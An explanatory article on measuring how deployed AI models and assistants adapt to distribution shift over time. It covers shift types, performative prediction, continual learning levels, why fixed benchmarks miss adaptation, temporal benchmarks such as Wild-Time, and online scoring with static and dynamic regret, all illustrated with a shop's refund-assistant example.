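# Evaluating how deployed AI models adapt to changing environments over time

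## What changes around a deployed model, and what counts as adapting

Developers train an AI model on past data and then release it into conditions that keep changing. Prices move, new slang replaces old, companies rewrite their rules, and people alter their habits, sometimes because of the model itself. Most tests score a model on items that all come from one source, in no particular order. A high score means that the model does well under the conditions the test sampled, but it doesn't show whether the model will keep doing well after those conditions end or whether its behaviour will change to suit the new ones. The study of adaptation in deployed models covers both questions. Its older branch deals with classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) working on endless streams of data, and its newer branch deals with assistants that run on language models and can keep notes between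 conversations.

### Three ways a distribution can shift

A distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs, and the right answers to them, occur. In the usual notation X stands for the input, Y for the right answer, and P(X, Y) for the probability of meeting the two together. Test items are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The joint probability splits in two equivalent ways:

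P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of answer Y given input X. Researchers classify shifts by which of these parts change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation P(Y | X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. During a wave of flu, for example, a clinic sees more flu cases, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. For example, a jacket that was fashionable five years ago should now be labeled unfashionable, even though the jacket hasn't changed.

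These kinds of change are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Suppose that nine in ten flu patients have a fever and two in ten other patients do. When flu accounts for a tenth of all patients, a feverish patient has flu with a probability of one third. When it accounts for half, the probability is 82%. Flu itself is the same, but a model should now give a different answer for the same symptom. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that a change in P(Y) normally changes P(Y | X) too, which is why a model's probabilities need recalibrating after label shift. They also describe a case where the categories never overlap and the same change meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift, so they stipulate which of the two it counts as.

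The terminology is also inconsistent. González and colleagues list prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift as other names for label shift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(Y | X) real drift. Despite the similar names, "concept drift" is much broader than "concept shift". *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution that affects a model's predictions, whatever the cause, and keeps "temporal distribution shift" for changes that occur as time passes.

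Distinguishing these kinds of shift is useful because adapting to each takes different evidence. For covariate shift, Dive into Deep Learning gives a correction that needs new inputs but not their labels. It weights each old training example by how much more likely its input is now than it was in training, which fails for inputs that could not have appeared in training. For label shift, a reasonably accurate classifier can estimate the new label frequencies from its predictions on new inputs and its known error rates. Concept shift requires new labels, from a person or some other source, because the inputs alone may not show that anything has changed. If everyone agreed overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats, the photographs would look the same as before.

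### Change over time

Shifts also differ in speed, which Khan and Sadaoui measure by the number of samples that pass before the new state is in place. An abrupt shift happens at a single point, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates abrupt and slower shifts with a reader of online news. Her interests change at once when she is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand, but more slowly when she starts thinking about buying a flat and reads more and more property news.

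"Gradual" change covers two distinct patterns. In the narrower sense, the old and new states coexist while the new one becomes more common, as with the reader's property news, so halfway through the change both the old and new rules apply. In incremental change, the world passes through intermediate states, so halfway through neither the starting rule nor the final one is right. For example, as a traffic camera's lens wears, its pictures get a little worse every month.

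Some changes recur. A recommendation system that did well all winter keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas, but one that discards everything it knew about winter will have to learn it again in December. One-off anomalies do not count as drift, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). But because we see only samples of a distribution, the first few cases after a real change look much like a run of flukes, so reacting quickly causes false alarms. Khan and Sadaoui describe a drift detector called EDDM, which tracks the distance between a classifier's successive errors. It catches moderately gradual change better than its predecessor DDM, which counts errors, but it is more sensitive to noise.

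Then there are the shifts that a model brings about itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default for an applicant and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default likelier. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results when the bank acts on a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training sets), and they judge the model by its average loss on that distribution:

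PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Z is a case and its outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for error. The parameters appear twice because they determine the predictions, which in turn influence the world.

The usual remedy is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the result, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the population is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. The final model fits the data produced by its own deployment, but another model may have a lower loss once deployed. In their toy case, the bias of a coin depends partly on an observed feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's own score, with strength ε. Retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the loss is lowest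 at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, these values are 0.25 and about 0.33. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) contrasts retraining after every such shift with methods for anticipating the shift a model will cause.

Few real shifts are purely of one origin. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

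Pₜ is the part of the world that changes independently of the model, and αₜ ranges from 0, where the model causes all of the change, to 1, where it causes none of it. According to the analysis, retraining on recent data keeps up when Pₜ changes slowly but does badly when Pₜ fluctuates fast.

### Robustness, adaptation, retraining and first learning

People use "adaptation" for at least four things, only one of which is adaptation by the system, so it helps to specify what is supposed to change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system's behaviour as p(· | z, x), the probabilities of its possible outputs given an input x and an internal state z, which can include the conversation so far, stored notes and the parameters. When z is held fixed, this is the system's behaviour rule, which describes what it would do with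 any input at that moment. The word "rule" is useless unless z is fixed, because any system, however much it changes, can be described as following a single rule that takes in its whole history.

A robust system keeps performing well after its environment changes, even though its rule stays the same. For example, a classifier trained only on photographs might also handle cartoons. A system adapts when its rule changes to fit a change in the environment. In retraining, the developer makes this change. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) call this "deployment adaptation" in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Using a credit-risk model and 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, they compared policies that choose each year whether to leave the model alone, recalibrate its probabilities, retrain it, or do both. Selective intervention gave steadier performance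 than retraining every year and cut the retraining-related cost by about 73%, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. The saving depends on their assumed costs, which make retraining five times as expensive as recalibration. The result is useful for running a lender's model, but it isn't evidence that the model can adapt, because the policy around the model made all the adjustments.

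The fourth is learning an environment that is new to the system but stable. Here the rule does change and errors do fall with experience, but the environment stays the same.

Suppose a shop with a customer-service assistant gives refunds for thirty days after purchase. On 1 March the company cuts the period to fourteen days. On 2 March a customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought twenty days ago. The right answer would have been yes in February, but now it is no. The company has caused an abrupt concept shift, and nothing in the wording of her message reveals it.

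Suppose first that the assistant reads the company's policy page before every answer. An employee has changed the page to "fourteen days", so the assistant turns the request down. This is robustness, because the assistant still follows the rule it had in February, which is to apply the policy on the page. But if the page counts as part of the input, the change is covariate shift rather than concept shift, because the inputs have changed while any given message and page still lead to the same answer as before. Whether an event is concept shift or covariate shift can therefore depend on where the tester draws the boundary of the system, and the tester has to draw it before scoring.

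Without the page, the assistant approves the refund, and the payment system rejects it with a note that the limit is fourteen days. If the assistant then refuses the next such request, it has adapted. If the company's engineers had instead rewritten the assistant's instructions overnight, customers would have seen the same correct refusals, but the engineers would deserve the credit. When judging the assistant, such a rewrite belongs in the same category as retraining.

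A different shop, which has always had a fourteen-day limit, installs the assistant in June. The assistant makes the same mistake, gets the same rejection and draws the same conclusion. Its errors could fall along the same curve as in March, but it is learning the shop's rule for the first time. It only has to correct a guess, whereas the assistant in March had to give up a rule that had worked. A test that only measures improvement in an unfamiliar shop cannot distinguish the two cases. The test needs to start with a period in which the old rule is correct and the system is shown to follow it.

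A change in the rule a model follows doesn't prove that it has adapted, either. If the payment system breaks down for an hour and rejects everything, and the assistant then stops granting refunds altogether, it has changed its behaviour even though the refund policy is the same.

### What a deployed system carries forward

How much a system can adapt depends on what it can keep. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish frozen systems, which carry nothing over from one interaction to the next, from three levels of continual learning. Continual learning here means change in a system's behaviour after release that comes from its own experience. They use "session" to mean a series of exchanges within one context window, which is the text the model takes in at once.

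| Level | What can change | How long it lasts | The refund assistant after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No time at all | Gives the old answer to the very next message |
| In-context | The contents of the current session | Until the session ends | Can be right for the rest of that conversation, then wrong with the next customer |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Can be right with later customers, if they share the store |
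| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters | Across sessions | Can be right later with no note to look up, if the update takes hold |

In-context learning is widely used in chat applications and in agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answering). Chatbot memory features, which belong to the storage-based level, are too. Changing a system's parameters in response to events after release was still at the research stage in May 2026. Systems can combine the levels, and storage and parameter updates can be separate for each user or shared by all. If the assistant keeps a separate memory for every customer, the lesson of the kettle helps only the woman who bought it. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out fine-tuning (further training) started by a user and new versions released by a developer, because these are one-off, deliberate acts. In the refund case, they fall under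 retraining.

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reserves "continual learning" for changes to a neural network's weights (its parameters) and treats memory and document retrieval as looking things up. By that definition, continual learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models by January 2026, and Barez thought it was fairly far off. Others use a wider definition that includes memory and retrieval, but the disagreement is mostly about wording. The wider definition is more useful for judging whether the assistant will get the next refund right, because a stored note can change the answer as surely as new weights can. Under that definition, though, "continual learning" describes only a mechanism, and a system can learn the wrong thing from experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues give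 this as one reason to follow a system's behaviour over time after release.

This raises the questions of how to judge adaptation and how to test for it. Under a response standard, a system adapts well if it quickly comes to fit current conditions, so the best assistant is the one that approves the fewest invalid refunds after 1 March. Under an anticipation standard, a system adapts well if it uses past evidence to prepare for future conditions. An assistant that has seen the company change its terms on 1 March two years running would do well, in the third year, to check them that morning before answering anyone. Under either standard, it remains to be settled what test would reveal adaptation, because the same correct refusal on 2 March can come from a page that an employee updated, an engineer's overnight work, or a note that the assistant made for itself.

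## Why a test from one fixed distribution does not measure adaptation

A fixed-distribution benchmark draws all its items from one distribution and ignores their order in scoring. It can measure skill at a task, and also robustness if the items come from conditions absent from the model's training, but it can't measure adaptation, however good the items are.

Suppose a test has n items, and let sᵢ be 1 if the system succeeds on item i and 0 if it fails. The score is

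S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The argument then has four steps:

1. S estimates the system's average success on items from the distribution that the test samples.
2. Testers usually reset the system after each item, so its result on item 12 does not depend on items 1 to 11. Shuffling the items therefore leaves the expected score unchanged.
3. Adaptation is a response to a change in the environment, and a change comes at some point in an order.
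4. A score that would be the same in any order does not depend on how a system responds to a change. So S cannot separate a system that adapts from one that does not.

### One hundred tasks with a change in the middle

Averaging and resetting cause separate problems. To see the effect of averaging alone, suppose two systems work through the same 100 tasks in the same order, without resets, and the environment changes after the 50th.

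| Tasks | Frozen system | Adapting system |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50, before the change | 90% (45 successes) | 80% (40 successes) |
| 51–60, just after it | 50% (5 successes) | 30% (3 successes) |
| 61–100 | 50% (20 successes) | 67.5% (27 successes) |
| All 100 | 70% | 70% |

The adapting system is five successes behind when the change comes and seven behind after task 60, and it catches up at task 100. The test ends in a tie only because the tester stopped there. If the new conditions last for another 100 tasks and both systems continue at their latest rates, the frozen system averages 60% over all 200 tasks and the adapting one just under 69%. If the change had instead come after the 90th of 100 tasks, the frozen system would have averaged 86% and the adapting one 75%. The success rates before and after the change are the same in each case, so the average mostly reflects how long the tester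 let each set of conditions last. A record of successes in task order shows the difference between the systems immediately.

Suppose the tester also resets both systems after every task. The frozen system still scores 70%, because it carries nothing over between tasks. The adapting system meets every new-style task as if it were the first. If it succeeds on 30% of these, it scores 80% on half of the tasks and 30% on the other half, or 55% overall. An ordinary benchmark would therefore put the adapting system 15 points behind the frozen one, even though it leads by 17.5 points once it has had ten tasks to adjust.

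Letting the system keep its notes while shuffling the tasks doesn't help much either, because old and new conditions then alternate at random and there is no lasting change to adapt to. In the refund example, the correct answer to the customer's question about a twenty-day-old kettle is "yes" in February and "no" in March. A shuffled pool contains the same question twice, with opposite answers. A careful benchmark maker would delete one copy or attach to each the policy in force at the time, which would make the item a test of whether the assistant can read a policy.

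This argument applies only when the test items are single tasks. A tester could instead write many short histories of tasks, each with a change partway through, and let the system keep its state throughout each one. The average score could then measure adaptation regardless of the order of the histories, because the tasks within each history stay in order.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

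An obvious first fix is to keep the dates on the data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Wild-Time*, using five datasets and six prediction tasks in which fashions, medical practice, news and research fields changed over the years. In their main protocol, they trained a model on the earlier years and tested it on the later ones. For comparison, they also tested it on held-out examples from the training years. The results below are for ordinary training, which minimises average error and ignores dates.

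| Task | Training years | Later test years | Score on training years | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook photo | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
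| News category from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predictions of death in hospital, which are scored by AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

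All six scores fall. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Even these figures are probably larger than a typical deployment would show, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop and chose the dividing year with the largest gap. They set out to study gradual change, so they excluded a drug-binding dataset whose drop was too sudden. An abrupt change like the shop's new refund limit is also outside the scope of their study.

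A drop could also mean that the later examples are harder. Wild-Time checked this by training models on data from all periods and testing them on the same later years. Accuracy on headlines rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, and the score for predicting deaths in hospital rose from 72.9 to 91.0, so the missing recent data seems to explain much of those drops. But accuracy on readmissions fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, which doesn't fit that explanation. A later reanalysis of Wild-Time data, discussed below, returns to this problem.

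The main protocol measures robustness over time. The developer trains the model once, and it stays the same throughout the test period. Its average score over the later years would not change if the tester put 2018 before 2016. Yao and colleagues also report the score for the worst year, which does use the dates, but the model still can't learn anything from one year that would help it in the next.

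Their second protocol uses a stream of data. At each time step, the researchers update the model with that step's labelled data and then score it on the next few steps, such as the next three years of headlines or six years of paper titles. Order matters because a model updated through 2014 differs from one updated through 2015. But the researchers choose when to update and supply the correct answers, so the result measures how well a retraining method works. In the refund example, the company would learn how well its engineers' monthly updates were working.

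None of the 13 methods tried reliably beat ordinary training under either protocol. In the main protocol, simple fine-tuning in date order raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, presumably because the model ended up fitting the most recent years more closely, but it lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. Yao and colleagues point out that many continual learning methods aim to preserve old skills, while their benchmark measures performance on later data. The models were small by today's standards, so the size of the drops is mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between the two protocols is still useful.

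### Reading a drift matrix

A single dividing year gives one comparison between past and future. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, July 2026) makes the comparison for every possible dividing year. The tasks were to classify yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female, predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and assign research abstracts from 2000 to 2025 to one or more of seven fields. The paper divides the reviews into half-year slices and the portraits and abstracts into yearly slices.

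For each slice i, they trained a model fᵢ on all the data up to and including that slice, and then tested it on every slice j. The results fill what they call a temporal drift matrix:

Mᵢⱼ = performance of fᵢ on slice j

The diagonal, where i = j, is performance on held-out data from the last period of training. Cells with j < i cover earlier periods, and cells with j > i cover future ones. Holzinger and Colletti summarise a model by its average on the diagonal, its average over all future cells, and the difference between the two, which they call decay. The matrix can also be used to compare models on the same test year. For example, testing a model trained through 1950 and one trained through 1970 on data from 1980 shows how much the extra twenty years of training data help.

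Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 models on the portraits. They trained 12 networks from scratch, using four designs in three sizes each. The designs ranged from multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in assumptions about images, to convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in the picture. For the other nine models, they took encoders that other developers had trained on large image collections, kept the encoders' parameters fixed, and trained only a simple classifier on top.

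The large convolutional network got about 93% right on data from its training period and 79% on data from future years, a drop of 13.7 points. The small perceptron fell only 7.1 points, but it started lower, going from 69% to 62%. The pretrained encoders fell by 7.9 to 10.4 points, also from fairly low starting points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features which make a model accurate in its own period, such as details around the eyes, are the first to stop being informative when styles change. They advise developers to consider how long a model will run between retrainings, since the model with the best score on its own period often degrades fastest.

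A model that decays less can still be less accurate on future years. The small perceptron had the least decay of all 21 models, but 15 of the other 20 were more accurate on future years. The large convolutional network decayed more and had the highest future accuracy. The 14 models with the best diagonal averages were also the 14 best on future years, in the same order. Part of the difference in decay arises because more accurate models have more accuracy to lose. Guessing gets about half of the portraits right, so a model that starts at 69% can lose only about 19 points before it does no better than guessing. The large convolutional network kept about 68% of its lead over guessing, while the small perceptron kept about 63%.

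On the reviews, the ranking of models did reverse. Among models trained only on data through the first half of 2014, recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, started with slightly lower error than simpler networks that ignore word order, but their average error on later reviews was higher (1.10 against 0.99). With training data through early 2020, the recurrent networks had lower error on future reviews too. On the research abstracts, most models performed almost equally well and lost only about three points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the language encoder they used throughout, which had already learned the relevant vocabulary.

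Measured decay also reflects both the age of a model and the difficulty of particular years. The large convolutional network trained through 1978 scored 85.9% on portraits from 1978 and 91.4% on those from later years. The network hadn't improved with age, so the later portraits must have been easier for it. Holzinger and Colletti also warn that their designs differ in size as well as type, and that they ran no formal significance tests.

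The researchers describe their study as measuring robustness before any adaptive intervention. Each cell in the matrix is the score of a model that has stopped learning, and the models in neighbouring rows differ because the researchers trained a separate one for each row. A test of adaptation therefore needs both data from different dates and a system that can carry something over from one date to the next.

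### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

There is a lot of evidence that the model that does best on an ordinary test usually does best after a shift as well, so a developer might answer that all this is unnecessary. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models did worse on ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure, but their accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimal places). On two other new test sets, r² was 0.95.

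They therefore proposed to measure robustness as the part of a model's shifted accuracy that its ordinary accuracy doesn't explain:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift, and β gives the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ typically reach after the shift. Taori and colleagues call ρ effective robustness. They compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, but the second still ends up more accurate, much as the convolutional network did on the portraits.

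Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of shift, including one that was partly a shift in time. For that shift, the researchers trained models to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, counting only the region of the world where each model did worst. Across 162 models, a linear fit between old and new accuracy had an R² of 0.984, after a standard transformation that stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. Changing a model's design, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies but rarely moved the model off the line.

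The same study found exceptions. On tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored between 50% (chance) and 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found cases in which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on data from a new distribution, so selecting models by ordinary accuracy would miss the ones that do best on the new data.

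Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed one way that higher accuracy on ordinary test data can go with lower accuracy on shifted data. They took an existing set of satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right label, randomly corrupted labels with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models. Among the models that completely memorised the corrupted training data, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relation was positive again when the labels were clean or the models stopped short of memorising. The researchers attribute the reversal to models memorising wrong labels by relying on irrelevant features, which do little harm until a shift changes them. In a simpler simulation, more data improved ordinary accuracy but reduced shifted accuracy. The satellite experiment used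 extreme label noise, so it shows that the relation can reverse but not how often it does.

Even if the relation held everywhere, it would only describe models that don't change during the test. It predicts how far a frozen system's accuracy will fall, but not whether a learning system will recover. In the 100-task example, a developer who chose by accuracy on the first 50 tasks would pick the frozen system. That choice would look right for the first ten tasks after the change, but wrong for the remaining 40.

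Researchers estimate β by running many models on data from after the shift. The shop has no such data before its refund policy changes, and a line fitted to satellite images can't replace it. At best, the shop could expect its most accurate assistant to remain the most accurate immediately after the change.

### Whether broad pretraining removes the need to adapt

For many kinds of covariate shift, a model may not need to adapt if its training data already covered nearly everything. In experiments by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but the gains were small. The best of these models beat the expected accuracy on new test sets by one or two percentage points, and one model with 300 million training images fell slightly below it. These were image classifiers from 2020, however, and today's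 models learn from far broader data.

Newer models have made it harder to test whether a model can handle new conditions. *Domain generalization* is the study of whether a model trained on some kinds of data, such as photographs, will work on others, such as sketches. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the categories in the field's standard benchmarks are not well separated, and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, does very well on them without further training. The paper suggests that CLIP's training data may already have included similar material. If so, the test conditions weren't new to CLIP. That familiarity is good for its users, but a high score is little evidence of how CLIP would perform in conditions that are new.

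No amount of pretraining can prepare a model for some changes. Imagine two shops with identical records up to the end of February. On 1 March, one cuts its refund period to fourteen days and the other keeps thirty. On 2 March, both receive the same request to refund a kettle, which only the thirty-day policy allows. A frozen assistant that cannot see the current policy will approve the refund with the same probability, p, in both shops. It is right with probability p in one shop and 1 − p in the other, so its average accuracy is 50% whatever p is. Data from before 1 March cannot raise that average, because the data is the same for both shops.

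An assistant that learns does no better with the first customer. But when the payment system rejects the refund in one shop and accepts it in the other, the assistant has evidence that distinguishes the two shops and can use it with the second customer. Pretraining may well help the assistant adapt by making it quicker to understand what a rejection means, but the only way to find out is to let it see the rejection and then test it again.

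A policy page that the assistant reads before every answer would avoid the problem, but only for changes that someone has noticed and written down.

### Fresh items and persisting environments

Some benchmark makers now add new items regularly. SWE-bench-Live, for instance, tests whether coding agents can fix problems reported in real software projects, and its maintainers keep adding recently reported ones. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* recommends dynamic benchmarking as one remedy for tests that no longer resemble the conditions in which people use a model.

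A refreshed benchmark can include questions that nobody had asked when a model's training ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. New questions also keep the test closer to current practice, so a model that has fallen behind may begin to score lower. In this respect, a refreshed benchmark resembles the main protocol of Wild-Time, with later test data added in stages.

But each new item is still a separate task. The agent receives a problem and a copy of the project as it stood at the time, works on it, and carries nothing over to the next one. Suppose its score is 60% on June's problems and 50% on July's. July's problems may have been harder, or the agent's knowledge of some software library may be out of date. The agent had no opportunity to learn from June's problems, so a failure to learn from them can't explain the drop. If the developer releases a new version in August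 and the score goes back up to 60%, the developer did the adapting. Shuffling the problems within any month's batch doesn't change the expected score, so the argument about order applies to each batch as it does to an old benchmark.

A persisting environment is one that the system returns to, where what it learned last time is still relevant. Suppose a coding agent works on the same project for months and keeps notes. In April it notes that the team runs its tests with a certain command. In June the team switches to another command. The old one still runs but skips half of the tests, so the note that was correct in April is now harmful. To see whether the agent adapts, a tester must have the same agent, with the same notes, work on the project before and after the switch. EvoArena, discussed later with the tests for language-model agents, uses environments that change in this way.

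The tasks in such a test don't have to be new. The tester could give the agent the same request in May and in July, although a refreshed benchmark would exclude the repeat. If the project has changed in between, the repeated request is the most informative item in the test, because a system that just reuses its earlier answer will get it wrong.

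## Judging adaptation by response to present conditions

Under the response standard, a tester judges how soon a system adapts to current conditions. This requires tasks in the order they arose, a way to score each answer as it comes, and some idea of how good the answers could have been.

### Scoring a stream as it arrives

Most studies use test-then-train scoring, also known as prequential evaluation, in which every item is first a test question and then a training example. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, give the steps for an image classifier:

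1. The stream reveals a batch of images.
2. The model predicts their labels.
3. The stream reveals the true labels.
4. The tester compares the predictions with the labels and records the score.
5. The model trains on the batch, and then the next batch arrives.

The model commits itself to an answer before it sees the label, so it can't score by memorising test items. The average of the scores so far is the system's online accuracy:

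Aₜ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ) / t

This is the ordinary benchmark average, where aᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But order now matters, because the model has learned from the first 59 items by the time it answers item 60.

A running average is slow to show a recovery. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with a change after the 50th, the adapting system's online accuracy is 80% when the change comes, just under 72% after task 60, and 70% at the end. It falls over the last 40 tasks even though the system's success rate more than doubles, from 30% on the ten tasks just after the change to 67.5% on the last 40. To see the recovery, the tester has to average over a sliding window of recent tasks. A shorter window shows more clearly when the change happened but gives a noisier curve.

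The windowed curve gives a drop and a recovery time. The drop is accuracy just before the change minus accuracy just after it, which is 50 points for the adapting system and 40 for the frozen one. The recovery time is the number of tasks between the change and the point at which accuracy reaches some target and stays there, so it depends on the target chosen. If the target is the system's own earlier accuracy of 80%, the adapting system never recovers, but perhaps no system could reach 80% under the new conditions. Suppose that an oracle, a reference model trained on data from the new period, gets 70%. The adapting system is within three points of that after ten tasks. The oracle is a fairer target, but the tester can build one only once data from the new period exists.

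If conditions drift slowly, there is no date from which to count. Rahman and Tabassum measure volatility, which for their credit-risk model is the average yearly movement in AUC plus the average yearly movement in calibration error (the gap between predicted and observed frequencies of default). A model that is equally bad every year therefore has zero volatility, and a sharp recovery from a shock increases volatility. They also define a downside version that counts only the years in which performance got worse. This removes the penalty for recovering, but it still has to be used with a measure of how good the performance is.

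The last thing to measure is how much of its earlier skill the system keeps. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2024) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it knew as it takes in new information. It contrasts this with backward transfer, in which new learning improves performance on old tasks. A tester can check for either by giving the model held-out items from earlier periods once the stream has ended. But a refund assistant that forgets the thirty-day rule does no worse at its job unless the shop brings the rule back.

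### Static and dynamic regret

Accuracy alone doesn't separate a poor learner from a hard stream. Regret addresses this by subtracting the cost that some reference policy would have incurred on the same stream. Let fₜ(x) be the cost of action x at step t, let xₜ be the action the system took, and let T be the number of steps. Then:

Static regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

Dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ minₓ fₜ(x)

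The sums run over all T steps. Static regret compares the system with the best single fixed action, chosen in hindsight, while dynamic regret compares it with the best action at each step.

Suppose 200 customers ask for refunds on twenty-day-old purchases, half of them before the shop cuts its refund limit to fourteen days and half after, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss. A frozen assistant that always approves makes 100 mistakes. Always refusing would also produce 100, so no fixed answer does better and the frozen assistant's static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret, measured against the correct answer for each customer, is 100. An assistant that makes three mistakes after the change and then learns the new limit has a static regret of −97 and a dynamic regret of 3. A system that never adapts can therefore score respectably on static regret, so the response standard needs dynamic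 regret.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give an example in which the action is a number between −1 and 2. The cost is x² in the first half of the stream and x² − 2x in the second. The best fixed action is ½, but a clairvoyant, who knows the costs in advance, plays 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. This lowers the total cost by T/4, where T is the length of the stream.

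### How much regret is avoidable

No system can match the clairvoyant if the world changes enough. To say how much is enough, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi add up the largest change in the cost of any action from each step to the next:

V = Σ maxₓ |fₜ(x) − fₜ₋₁(x)|

The variation budget is the upper limit on this sum. The same budget can cover a few large jumps or many small changes. The results apply to convex costs, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, and to systems that receive only noisy feedback.

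The main result is that if V grows more slowly than T, there are policies whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If V grows in proportion to T, then for every policy there is an environment within the budget in which its regret also grows in proportion to T.

Suppose the company tosses a coin after every tenth customer to choose between a fourteen-day and a thirty-day limit. No assistant can know the result before it answers the next customer, so on average it gets half of those answers wrong, or five per hundred customers, however much experience it has.

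Below that threshold, Besbes and colleagues work out how fast regret must grow. When the system gets a noisy reading of the slope of the cost, the best achievable regret in a stable environment is of the order of √T. In a changing one it is of the order of

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Over a million steps with V fixed at 1, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Even a single lasting change can substantially reduce performance, because a system that must keep checking for changes cannot fully settle on one behavior.

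The policy that achieves this rate is surprisingly crude. It takes an algorithm that does well against the best fixed action and restarts it every Δ steps. If the algorithm's static regret over Δ steps is G(Δ), the dynamic regret of the whole procedure is at most

(T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2ΔV

with T/Δ rounded up. The left-hand term is the cost of learning from scratch again and again, and the right-hand term is the cost of relying on old lessons while the world moves. With G(Δ) of the order of √Δ, the two balance when Δ is about (T/V)^(2/3). For a million steps this means restarting every 10,000 steps if V is 1, and every 100 steps if V is 1,000.

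*Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, a companion paper by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, treats the case where a system chooses among K options and sees only the result of the one it chose. They describe a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting", because estimates based on few past observations are noisy and estimates based on many are out of date. The best achievable regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K. For the lower bound, they imagine an environment that periodically redraws the best option at random and gives it too small an advantage for any system to find it reliably before the next redraw.

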